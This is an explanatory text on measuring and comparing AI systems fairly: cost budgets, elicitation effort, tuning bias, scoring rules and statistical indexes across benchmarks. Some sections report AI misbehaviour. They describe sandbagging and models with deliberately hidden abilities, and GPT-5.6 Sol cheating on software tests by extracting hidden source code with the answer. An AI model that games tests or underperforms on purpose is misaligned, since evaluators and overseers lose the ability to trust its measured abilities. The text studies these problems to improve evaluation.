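Published comparisons also favor different systems depending on whether the budget is measured in tokens, time or money. In the engineering tests, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 when both used the same number of tokens. At the full time limit, Fable 5.2 scored 10 points higher, and its average attempt cost $105, compared with $235 for Astra. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed models operating an ordinary computer desktop. Astra with a high reasoning setting and Gemini 3.8 Flash with a low one both scored 91.6% and took about the same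 time, but Astra cost $0.71 per task and Gemini $0.11.

A model can even finish a task sooner when it generates more tokens. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium, the model generated more than twice as many tokens per task. But the average time fell from 492 to 268 seconds because it made fewer useless clicks and keystrokes. Its score also rose, from 34% to 58%.

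The right measure depends on which resource is scarce for the user. Money is a good measure for a company that processes thousands of documents overnight, and for estimating what an attacker could afford. Time matters more when a customer is waiting for a reply, though it varies with the provider's hardware and how busy its servers are. Tokens are useful for tracking one model family in one harness, because price cuts don't affect them. They are less suitable for comparing different developers' models, which may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

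Prices also go out of date. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* recalculated old results at each model's latest known prices, so that a system tested before a price cut would not look more expensive than it is now. An evaluator who logs the time and the number of input, cached and output tokens at each step can do the same, and can draw all three curves from one set of runs.

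## Judging whether enough elicitation effort was spent

Even when two systems have the same budget, their scores don't show how large each one's elicitation gap is. A reader has to judge that from the record of the work, which should include what the evaluator tried, which tasks they tuned on, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.

### Running an elicitation experiment

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, published a procedure for elicitation in March 2024. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a later checklist with many of the same elements. Together they suggest roughly these steps:

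1. Measure a baseline with a simple harness and a plain prompt.
2. Set some tasks aside for the final test, and decide how to analyse the results before seeing any.
3. Run the system on the remaining tasks (the development tasks), read the failed attempts and sort them by cause.
4. Fix what can be fixed, run the development tasks again, and repeat.
5. Freeze the setup and run it once on the test tasks.

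UK AISI also asks for a pilot study before the main experiment. Its researchers report both the techniques that helped and those that didn't, which saves colleagues from repeating failed experiments and lets readers see whether the evaluator tried an obvious improvement.

Most of the judgement goes into the third step. METR sorts failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
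|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small, general fix would remove it | The harness accidentally cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it, even if it first appears on the test tasks |
| Real: it has no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to reduce it on the development tasks, then accept what remains |
| Trade-off: fixing it for one task may harm others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Either treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and accept what remains |

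An attentive person should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure in the model's behavior without any expertise in the task. The failure should also recur, usually in the same direction. For example, a model that keeps giving up with most of its budget unspent has a spurious problem, but one that overestimates some costs and underestimates others probably has a real one. The evaluator can stop tuning after dealing with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure, or after addressing the five biggest causes of failure if new ones keep replacing them.

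When a model fails a test task for a spurious reason, METR's guidelines let the evaluator fix the problem and rerun the task, repair the attempt and let the model continue, or count the attempt as a success. That leniency suits the guidelines' purpose of avoiding underestimates of dangerous abilities. In a comparison, it could favour whichever model the evaluator treated more generously, so both models should get the same repairs and reruns, and spurious failures should not count as successes for either. The guidelines also ask for a written explanation of every failed test run, which an outsider can check against the transcript.

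METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" because it had not yet run a full evaluation that way. Its current practice is similar. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a harness and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then make six runs on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. They check whether any runs earned high scores by exploiting the scoring and whether the token budget was large enough. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. NAAIMES (2026), the international measurement network whose guide the first section quoted, now includes elicitation experiments in its advice to third-party evaluators.

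### Why tuning on the test tasks inflates the score

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 test tasks and reports the best score. All the prompts have the same true success rate, 60%, so each score has a standard error of 4.9 points. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, then by the formula for the best of *n* versions, the reported score overstates the true rate by an average of 4.9 × 1.87 × √0.2, or about 4 points.

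Tuning by hand can inflate a score more than picking from a fixed list, because the evaluator reads the failures and writes fixes for them. A hint that lets the system solve five more of the 100 test tasks, and helps with nothing else, raises the score by 5 points. Enough such hints could bring the score close to 100% without improving the system on new tasks. None of the earlier corrections for selection can remove this inflation.

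The inflation can be small if the evaluator rarely looks at the scores. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI models build harnesses for a weaker model and tune them on 195 questions with known answers. The builders scored their harnesses on those questions an average of about five times. The best tuning score was on average 2.1 points higher than the score on the full set of 3,900 questions, and the gap reached 4.8 points for harnesses that GPT-5.5 built.

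METR treats a much higher score on development tasks than on test tasks as a warning sign, especially if the system fails in different ways on the two sets. It recommends also testing a version with less tuning. If that version does better on the test tasks, the extra tuning hurt performance.

### Measuring effort and plotting the score against it

Evaluators can record effort as engineer-days, the number of configurations tried, or money spent on staff and computing. Each measure is incomplete. Engineer-days don't reflect the engineers' skill, and a hundred small changes to a prompt's wording count as a hundred configurations even if nobody tried a new tool.

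The study by Qian and colleagues, published in August 2026, shows how misleading a count of configurations can be. The target model, GPT-5.4-mini, answered questions that require working out what other people know, believe or want. In one part, Claude Opus 4.7 built the harness six times at each of four levels of reasoning effort.

| Harness | Accuracy | Gain over the previous row | Average number of tuning evaluations |
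|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.488 | | |
| Built at low effort | 0.711 | 22.3 points | 3.2 |
| Medium | 0.793 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| High | 0.807 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Extra high | 0.856 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

Accuracy rose at every effort level, but the builder evaluated its harness about as often at medium effort as at extra high. Across all builder models, the number of evaluations barely correlated with final accuracy (0.17). The quality of the builder's ideas mattered much more than how often it tested them.

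The results also show that unequal effort can reverse a ranking. Without a harness, GPT-5.4 scored 0.619, 13 points above the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. With even a low-effort harness, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.711, so giving a harness only to the smaller model would have put it ahead.

Some of these gains, however, are weak evidence of what GPT-5.4-mini can do, because the harnesses could answer questions with ordinary code. In one extra-high build, which scored 0.879, code and fixed rules answered almost every question. An evaluator can check for this by putting a much weaker model into the finished harness. If the score barely falls, most of it comes from the harness rather than the model. The benchmarks were also made up of short questions, and the curve might look different for long tasks with tools.

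To plot a score against effort without tuning on the test tasks, an evaluator can save a copy of the setup after one, two, four and eight engineer-days, then run all the copies on the test tasks after the tuning is over. The final copy gives the headline score, even if an earlier one happens to do better. Suppose this produces the following results for two models:

| Engineer-days on each model | Model A | Model B |
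|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 45% |
| 2 | 60% | 53% |
| 4 | 64% | 60% |
| 8 | 65% | 66% |

A's developer could spend eight days on eliciting A's performance and one on B's, and report a lead of 20 points. With equal effort, A leads by 7 points after one day, and the two are practically level after eight. Doubling the effort from four days to eight added 1 point for A and 6 for B, so B probably has more to gain from further work.

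### What uneven tuning does to a trend line

METR has been open about its uneven elicitation effort. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated time horizons for models released since 2019 and found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days. They spent two to three engineer-weeks on tuning for each of two models, OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the others on the same harnesses with minor changes at most. They therefore call their results a reasonable lower bound and say that some models may be somewhat more capable than the scores show.

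If poor tuning halved every model's measured horizon, the trend line would move down but keep its slope, so the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving the horizons would delay the predicted date of a one-month horizon by only about 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

Uneven tuning is more serious because it can change the slope. Suppose true horizons double every 207 days and we compare two models released 414 days apart, so the newer model's true horizon is four times as long. If extra tuning multiplies only the newer model's measured horizon by 1.5, the ratio becomes six, or 2.58 doublings, and the apparent doubling time falls to 160 days. If the models were released six years apart, the same mistake would only lower it to about 196 days. Uneven tuning therefore distorts long trends much less than short ones,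 and claims that progress has recently sped up depend on short ones.

The direction of the error in METR's data is hard to determine because both of the heavily tuned models came out in 2024. Extra work on them would make progress look faster up to 2024 and slower from 2024 to 2025. To measure either effect, we would need both models' time horizons before and after tuning.

Later checks are mildly reassuring. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested the developers' own coding products and found that they did not appear to give longer horizons than METR's default harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. This makes it less likely that METR's harnesses badly underestimated those two models, but it is weak evidence about other models or about fine-tuning. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*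 (2026) explains that some of the omitted models were no longer available and others, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the harness. The work of adapting a harness can therefore affect which models appear on a trend line, as well as their scores.

### Testing the techniques on concealed abilities

Nobody knows the true level of ability that elicitation should reach in an ordinary model. *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, avoided this problem by using models in which the researchers had hidden a known ability. They hid it in some models with an established method and in others with a new method designed to resist elicitation. They then tried to recover it with prompting, steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) and fine-tuning (training the model further on examples).

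On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the actual ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the more resistant models. Combining techniques also seemed to help. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

This is good evidence that a thorough search through prompts can miss an ability the model has. An evaluator who tried prompts on the programming task until the score leveled off would have been wrong to conclude that the model couldn't program. This matters for outside evaluators, who often can't fine-tune a company's model. But someone had deliberately hidden the ability in these models. An ordinary model may fall short because it handles a tool badly or gives up early, and a different technique may work best in those cases.

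### Whether elicitation can set an upper limit

An evaluator needs further assumptions to infer an upper limit on a model's dangerous ability from a low score. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a 2025 analysis by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates two cases. In the first, the worry is what people could do with the model. The evaluator hires a red team to play the part of attackers, and its best result can serve as a limit if it has more skill and labor than the real attackers would. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, but they don't outmatch everyone who experiments with openly released models. The limit also goes out of date as new techniques appear, so the evaluator has to repeat the test.

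In the second case, the worry is that the model itself performs worse in the test than it would in use, perhaps deliberately (which researchers call sandbagging). Fine-tuning could remove the problem, but Redwood Research argues that this depends on several assumptions:

- If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also does so on the training tasks.
- The training rewards better performance, so the graders must be able to recognise it, or the human demonstrations must be at least as good as the model's best work.
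- The training has enough examples to actually change the model's behavior.

These assumptions can fail for ordinary reasons. If ten dangerous tasks are split evenly between training and testing, a model might underperform on only one test task, and training on the five training tasks might not correct it. Human demonstrations can also teach a method that suits people better than models. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like the experts might make them worse.

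Tests on models with concealed abilities are a limited check on whether training can bring out those abilities. Redwood Research notes that researchers built the underperformance into those models, and natural underperformance might respond differently to training. Researchers also can't set up a test for an ability they have never observed. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question" and doesn't conclude that elicitation is useless.

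Some people argue that current models have large abilities that no evaluation has come close to revealing. One such claim is that today's best models could automate nearly all current AI research if a strong team spent four years learning to get the most out of them. Nobody has spent four years working with one of these models, so existing evaluations can't refute the claim. Critics object that such claims may be untestable in practice, because a believer can always blame a failure on too little effort. The same objection applies to confident denials based on a few weeks of testing.

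The most direct test would be to give several teams a large budget to work separately on one model, using every available method, including fine-tuning. The teams would agree in advance on the tasks, the target score and the amount of effort. If no team came near the target and every team's scores levelled off as effort increased, the claim would lose much of its support for that level of effort. If one team reached it, the result would show how far ordinary evaluations had underestimated the model. Developers have little reason to pay for this, because they replace their leading models every few months and usually gain more by moving to the next one. Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence is indirect, such as curves of score against effort and trends across models.

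METR sets a more modest standard, asking evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better on the test tasks. They don't have to rule out that someone who tried 100 strategies would find one that worked. Ideally, a second team then tests the declaration by trying to beat the score. Evaluators can't always make this declaration. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models, small changes to the harness brought large gains and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable, so it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do.

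### When to stop

To rank two models, an evaluator should spend equal effort on both and can stop long before either reaches its best performance. Equal effort means the same number of engineer-days from equally skilled people, with the same kinds of technique allowed for each model. Alternating between the models helps, because an evaluator who finishes one before starting the other brings what they learned on the first to the second.

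The same elicitation effort can raise one model's score more than another's. Qian and colleagues had the same five builder models make harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 points on average and Gemini gained 11, which cut Gemini's lead from 27 points to 12. Gemini did worse with a harness than without one in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, mostly where it had already scored well. A ranking should therefore state how much effort each model received, and buyers should look at results for the amount of effort they could put in themselves.

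An evaluator estimating an upper limit should keep adding effort until the returns are small, and should define "small" before starting. One reasonable rule is to stop when two consecutive doublings of effort each add less than 2 points. A single small gain is weak evidence that the limit is near. Opus 4.7's harnesses improved by only 1.4 points between medium and high effort but by 4.9 at the next level, and a harness designed by people reached 0.939, another 8 points higher.

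A curve can also flatten because the evaluator left another setting too low. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) gave one model 50 circuit-design tasks at five levels of reasoning effort. Extending the time from two hours to six added nothing at the three lower levels, but added 6 points at the second-highest and 10 at the highest. An evaluator who had tested only the lower levels would have concluded that two hours was enough. Before treating a plateau as a limit, an evaluator should change the other main settings, and try fine-tuning if the developer allows it.

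If the evaluator achieved neither equal effort nor small returns, the comparison needs an explicit margin for what further tuning might add. One way to estimate it is to extend the curve. If the last step of effort added *g* points, and each further step adds a fraction *r* of the gain before it, all the remaining steps together add

$$\text{margin} = \frac{g\,r}{1-r}$$

With gains of 8 and then 4 points, *r* is 0.5 and the margin is 4 points. But this formula assumes that the gains shrink steadily. It gives a margin of 0.3 points for Opus 4.7's harnesses after the high-effort builds, where the gains were 8.2 and 1.4 points, even though the human-designed harness shows that at least 13 points were still available.

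It is safer to base the margin on how much similar systems gained when someone later retuned them on similar tasks. Suppose A scored 70% after several weeks of tuning and B scored 58% with default settings. If tuning has raised the default scores of comparable models by 5 to 15 points, B could reach 63% to 73%, so the evidence doesn't show which model is better. If B had scored 40%, the same gains would bring it to between 45% and 55%, and A would remain ahead unless B gained far more from tuning than any of the earlier models did.

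## Combining unequal evidence into one comparison

Each method so far deals with one distortion, such as selected runs, a different harness or too little tuning. People comparing two systems usually have several results that differ in more than one of these ways, and have to combine them into a single judgement. They first need to check whether the evaluators marked the results by the same rule, because no later correction can fix a difference in what counted as success.

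### Results marked by different rules

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted attempts in which Sol cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness (METR, 2026).

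| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The same choice matters much less for an ordinary success rate. If a system solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30, it scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if those attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. Sol's time horizon moved much further because it depends on the longest tasks, and METR has few of those. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

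Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out assumes Sol would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat, which is doubtful if it cheated mainly when it was stuck. The safest way to compare two systems is to apply the same rule to both. METR's standard rule gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours for Sol, and an earlier evaluation gave at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. But Sol's interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so these figures don't establish which horizon is longer. METR does not regard any of Sol's three values as a robust measurement. It also believes the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators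 using the same rule could still get different results.

Partial credit causes a similar problem. OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts and emails. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which looks like a lead of 52 points. However, the graders check an average of about 27 separate points per task, and the two figures use those checks differently. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the available credit that a system earns on task *i*, *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the two scores as

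$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i \qquad\qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(s_i=1)$$

Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, while Opus 4.8's 20.6% is a binary score. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, which reduces Astra's lead to about 18 points. The partial scores are still not fully comparable, because Astra's covers only the 82 tasks that work without internet access in an August release of the benchmark, while Opus 4.8 attempted all 108 tasks in a June release.

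OpenAI's own table has a better comparison. It also lists a partial score for Claude Opus 5, 70.2%, on the same 82 tasks from the August release. Astra's 72.6% is 2.4 points higher. The standard error depends on how much the task scores vary, but with 82 tasks and Astra's average it could be as large as 4.9 points, so the lead is too small to be convincing without the task-by-task results.

Readers cannot work out Astra's binary score from its partial score of 72.6%. The binary score could be anything from 0%, if Astra fell short on every task, to 72.6%, if it finished that share of the tasks and earned nothing on the rest. Among other systems, the two scores are only loosely related.

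| System | Partial score | Binary score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 53.3% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, modified test | 77.9% | 41.7% |

GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial credit but clearly behind it on finished tasks. Opus 4.8 and Qwen-CUA-Max, whose figures come from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), also rank in a different order on each score. The last two rows come from Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, which tracks published results. Sai's partial score is almost the same as Astra's, so a reader might guess that Astra finishes about 28% of the tasks, but that guess could easily be wrong by 10 points. A published binary score would be far better evidence. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page avoids the problem by charting the binary score and keeping the partial score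 alongside it.

Whether someone can rescore a result depends on which records the evaluator kept.

| What is available | What a reader can do |
|---|---|
| Saved outputs from every task, and the grader | Mark them again under either rule |
| A partial score for each task | Calculate both scores, on all tasks or a shared subset |
| Pass or fail for each task | Calculate the binary score on a shared subset, but not the partial score |
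| One overall partial score | Set an upper limit on the binary score |
| Results on altered tasks | Leave them out, or run the system again on the original tasks |

Fable 5.1's result belongs in the last row. Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading, and regrading the old outputs would correct only the grading. So Fable 5.1's 77.9% should not be ranked against Astra's 72.6%.

Smaller scoring decisions can also matter when scores are close. In *RSIAgent*'s tests, a setup failure left one of the 82 tasks without a valid score, and the researchers counted it as zero for both systems they compared. If another team gave its system credit for that task or excluded it, that choice alone could make the scores differ by up to 1.2 points.

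### Benchmarks missing from the evidence

Two systems are often hard to compare because they have results on different benchmarks. In a table with a row for each system and a column for each benchmark, most cells would be empty. The reasons those cells are empty affect what a reader can infer from the filled ones.

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. If a computer fault deletes results at random, the data are "missing completely at random", and the remaining results are a smaller but fair sample. If evaluators skip old models on new benchmarks, the gaps depend on the release date, which the reader knows and can allow for. Statisticians confusingly call these data "missing at random". If a developer leaves out a result because it was poor, the gap depends on the missing score itself. These data are "missing not at random", and the reader can't tell from the published scores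 how poor the missing ones were.

The effect of selective reporting can be large even when every published number is accurate. Suppose two systems are equally good overall, but the difference between them on any one benchmark varies around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points. If one developer tests both on ten benchmarks and publishes the five most favorable, its system will lead by about 3 points on average in the published results.

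Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can improve a method's ranking. They tested 13 methods for forecasting series such as monthly sales or hourly temperatures on more than a dozen public datasets. They ranked the methods on subsets of these datasets and recorded the best rank each method achieved. Published forecasting studies typically use three to six datasets.

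| Datasets reported | Methods that could claim first place | Methods that could claim a top-three place |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not stated | 77% |

Depending on which four datasets were chosen, six of the 13 methods could truthfully be called the best. One of them was Informer, which ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets. The study also found that using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

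These percentages show what a determined developer could do, because the researchers searched for each method's most flattering subset. They don't show how often anyone does it, and the effect may differ in size for AI benchmarks, where a strong model tends to do well on most tests. But choosing a favorable subset works the same way there, and it can even make a useless idea look good. An earlier paper, *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), describes a "method" that throws away the first quarter of every series before comparing them. It beat the ordinary comparison on all 20 datasets the researchers chose to report, although the full archive showed that it was a bad idea. The paper also points out that an outsider has essentially no way to tell whether someone chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

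A developer may also have an innocent reason for leaving a cell empty. OpenAI's table for Astra has no OSWorld 2.0 score for Claude Fable 5.1, possibly because Fable 5.1's published result came from the modified test. OpenAI did include a test that Astra lost, Humanity's Last Exam, on which Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and Astra 57.2%.

A reader can reduce the problem by choosing the list of benchmarks before looking at the scores, then asking for any scores that are missing. If those scores remain unavailable, the reader can still put limits on the average lead. In the ten-benchmark example, suppose the five published leads average 3 points and the smallest is 1 point. If the developer published its five best results, no unpublished lead can exceed 1 point, so the average over all ten is at most 2 points. If the reader also thinks the system is unlikely to be more than 10 points behind on any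 missing benchmark, the average is probably at least −3.5 points, so either system could be ahead overall.

### Placing different benchmarks on one scale

When the missing results are not too selective, a statistical model can compare systems that took different tests. One such approach, item response theory, comes from education, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exam papers. It estimates how hard each test is from the results of everyone who took it, and gives more credit for a good score on a hard test.

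Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a version of this idea to whole benchmarks. They predict the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is the model's capability, *D<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α<sub>b</sub>* is its slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability, and it is steep when most of the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard.

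The method needs overlapping tests. Suppose system A took only benchmark 1 and scored 70%, and system B took only benchmark 2 and scored 45%. These scores alone can't tell us which system is better, because benchmark 2 might be much harder or much easier. Now suppose a third system, R, took both, scoring 50% on benchmark 1 and 30% on benchmark 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both slopes be 0.1. Rearranging the formula gives

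$$C_m-D_b=\frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

On benchmark 1, A's capability is 8.5 units above the benchmark's difficulty and R's is equal to it, so A is 8.5 units more capable than R. On benchmark 2, R is 8.5 units below the difficulty and B is 2 units below it, so B is 6.5 units more capable than R. A is therefore 2 units more capable than B.

That lead depends entirely on R. If R had scored 25% on benchmark 2 instead of 30%, the same calculation would put B 9.0 units above R and half a unit ahead of A. A 5-point error in a third system's score can therefore reverse the order of two systems whose own scores haven't changed. More overlap between the benchmarks makes the comparison more reliable, because such errors tend to average out across many shared systems.

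Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. To fit the formula, they started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used a least-squares routine to adjust them all together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the recorded ones. The routine also applied a small penalty to large values.

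The data alone cannot fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does halving them all while doubling the slopes. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. As a result, only the differences between models' capabilities are meaningful, not a single value such as GPT-5's 2.65.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer way of fitting the index, which uses Bayesian statistics to find a range of plausible values for each capability rather than a single best value. Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts the benchmarks on a common range. The curve is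 almost flat near 0% and 100%, so scores there give little information about a model's position on the scale.

A single number worked better than one might expect. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula in the 2025 study explained an average of 71% of the variation between models. Its capability estimates also closely tracked METR's time horizons. But the errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. If A is better at coding and B at vision, their order on a single scale depends on how many coding and vision benchmarks are in the data. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

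Adding dimensions can help. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rates each test-taker on four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. A buyer who needs one skill should still look at tests of that skill, since a specialised model can have a low index and be the best choice.

The overlap between sets of results has to be strong enough to support the comparison. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, an online note that draws on an Anthropic system card, explains that few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's internal scores are not directly comparable with the public index.

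### Scores from different protocols in the same index

Item response theory adjusts for some tests being harder than others, but not for one model taking the same test under better conditions than another. If a harness helps every model on a benchmark equally, the benchmark's estimated difficulty falls and the models' estimated capabilities stay about the same. If only one developer uses that harness, the estimated capability of its model rises.

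Epoch AI met a gap of this kind with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. The developer claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. It attributed the gap to different evaluation settings, though it could not identify which ones. (The eight comparisons discussed earlier, most of them with later models, showed much smaller gaps.)

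The effect of a 10-point gap on the index depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI gives slopes of 0.08 for WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. Moving from 55% to 65% therefore corresponds to 5.2 ECI points on WeirdML and 2.0 on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. A difference in settings could therefore look like a substantial advance if the estimate relied on one benchmark with a shallow slope.

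Other benchmarks reduce the effect of an error in one score only if they don't share that error. If a model has four equally informative scores and one is too high by the equivalent of 5 index points, its index rises by a little over 1 point. If its developer used a favorable harness that inflated all four scores by that much, the index rises by the full 5 points. More scores from the same developer would narrow the published interval around the wrong value.

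Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* shows that the index combines Epoch AI's own runs, outside leaderboards and scores reported by developers. Ho and colleagues note that the outside results generally don't use the same harness for every model. The published formula allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, but it has no term for who ran the test. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers' reports may be selective, and relies on its own runs and independent leaderboards to reduce the bias, since those results are published whatever the outcome. This is a sensible safeguard against missing results, but it does less to address unequal harnesses. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a post about the study, lists better infrastructure for like-for-like scores as remaining work.

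The index is therefore more useful for long trends and large differences than for ranking two leading models that are a point or two apart. Before using it for a close comparison, a reader should check whether the order stays the same when only independently run benchmarks are included.

### Estimating the bias of each kind of source

One way to deal with unequal quality is to put the bias into the statistical model. A hierarchical model could extend the formula like this:

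$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)+\beta_k+u_j, \qquad u_j\sim N(0,\tau_k^2)$$

Here *μ* is the expected score, *β<sub>k</sub>* is the typical bias of one kind of source, such as developers' reports, and *u<sub>j</sub>* is the extra bias of one developer. The spread *τ<sub>k</sub>* is how much bias varies between developers. Independent runs in a common harness can serve as the reference, with a bias of zero. The model is hierarchical because it treats each developer's bias as a draw from a population, so the estimated bias of a developer with few results is close to the typical bias.

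This method uses all the evidence and gives less weight to sources whose bias is hard to predict. It can produce a probability that one system is better. But it needs systems with both kinds of result. If only developer X has tested X's models, a capable model with an accurate score and a weaker model with an inflated score fit the data equally well, so the estimate depends on what the analyst assumed about X.

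The assumptions also have to suit the test. In the earlier comparison on GPQA Diamond, seven developers' scores averaged about 1 point higher than Epoch AI's. Subtracting 1 point from a developer's score would be reasonable for another set of short science questions, but not for an agent benchmark, where changing the harness has moved scores by tens of points.

### Calculating worst-case bounds

The simpler method is to state the largest bias that seems plausible and calculate the range of scores that remain possible. If a published score *y* could be too high by anything from *b*<sub>min</sub> to *b*<sub>max</sub>, the range is

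$$\left[\,y-b_{max}-1.96\,SE,\;\; y-b_{min}+1.96\,SE\,\right]$$

Suppose system A scored 60% on 200 tasks when an independent evaluator ran it once in a common harness. System B's developer reports 70% on 200 tasks of the same kind. From what is known about the developer's method, picking the best run could have added up to 3 points, and using its own harness instead of the common one could have added up to 15. We want to know which system would do better in the common harness.

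A's result needs no correction for bias. Its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 points, so its range is about 53% to 67%. B's standard error is 3.2 points. B's true score could be as low as 70 − 18 − 6, or 46%, if both biases added the maximum, and as high as 70 + 6, or 76%, if neither added anything.

| | Reported score | Possible bias | Range in the common harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | none | 53% to 67% |
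| System B | 70% | 0 to 18 points too high | 46% to 76% |

Two systems' ranges can overlap slightly even when one system is clearly ahead, so the difference has to be calculated separately. Before accounting for sampling error, B could be from 8 points behind A to 10 points ahead. The standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.2²), or 4.7 points, which adds about 9 points at each end. B could therefore be from 17 points behind to 19 points ahead, so the evidence doesn't show which system is ahead.

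The calculation also shows which new evidence would most narrow the range for the difference between the systems. The table gives the width of that range after each possible step.

| Next step | Width of the range |
|---|---|
| None | 37 points |
| B's developer publishes the average of its runs instead of the best | 34 |
| The evaluator tests A on 1,000 tasks instead of 200 | 32 |
| The evaluator runs B once on 200 tasks in the common harness | 19 |

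Running B once in the common harness removes both sources of bias, while testing A on five times as many tasks reduces only part of the sampling error. If B attempts the same 200 tasks as A, the paired method from the first section should narrow the range further. The run might still not show which system is better, for example if B scored 61%, but the evaluator would then know that the two are fairly close.

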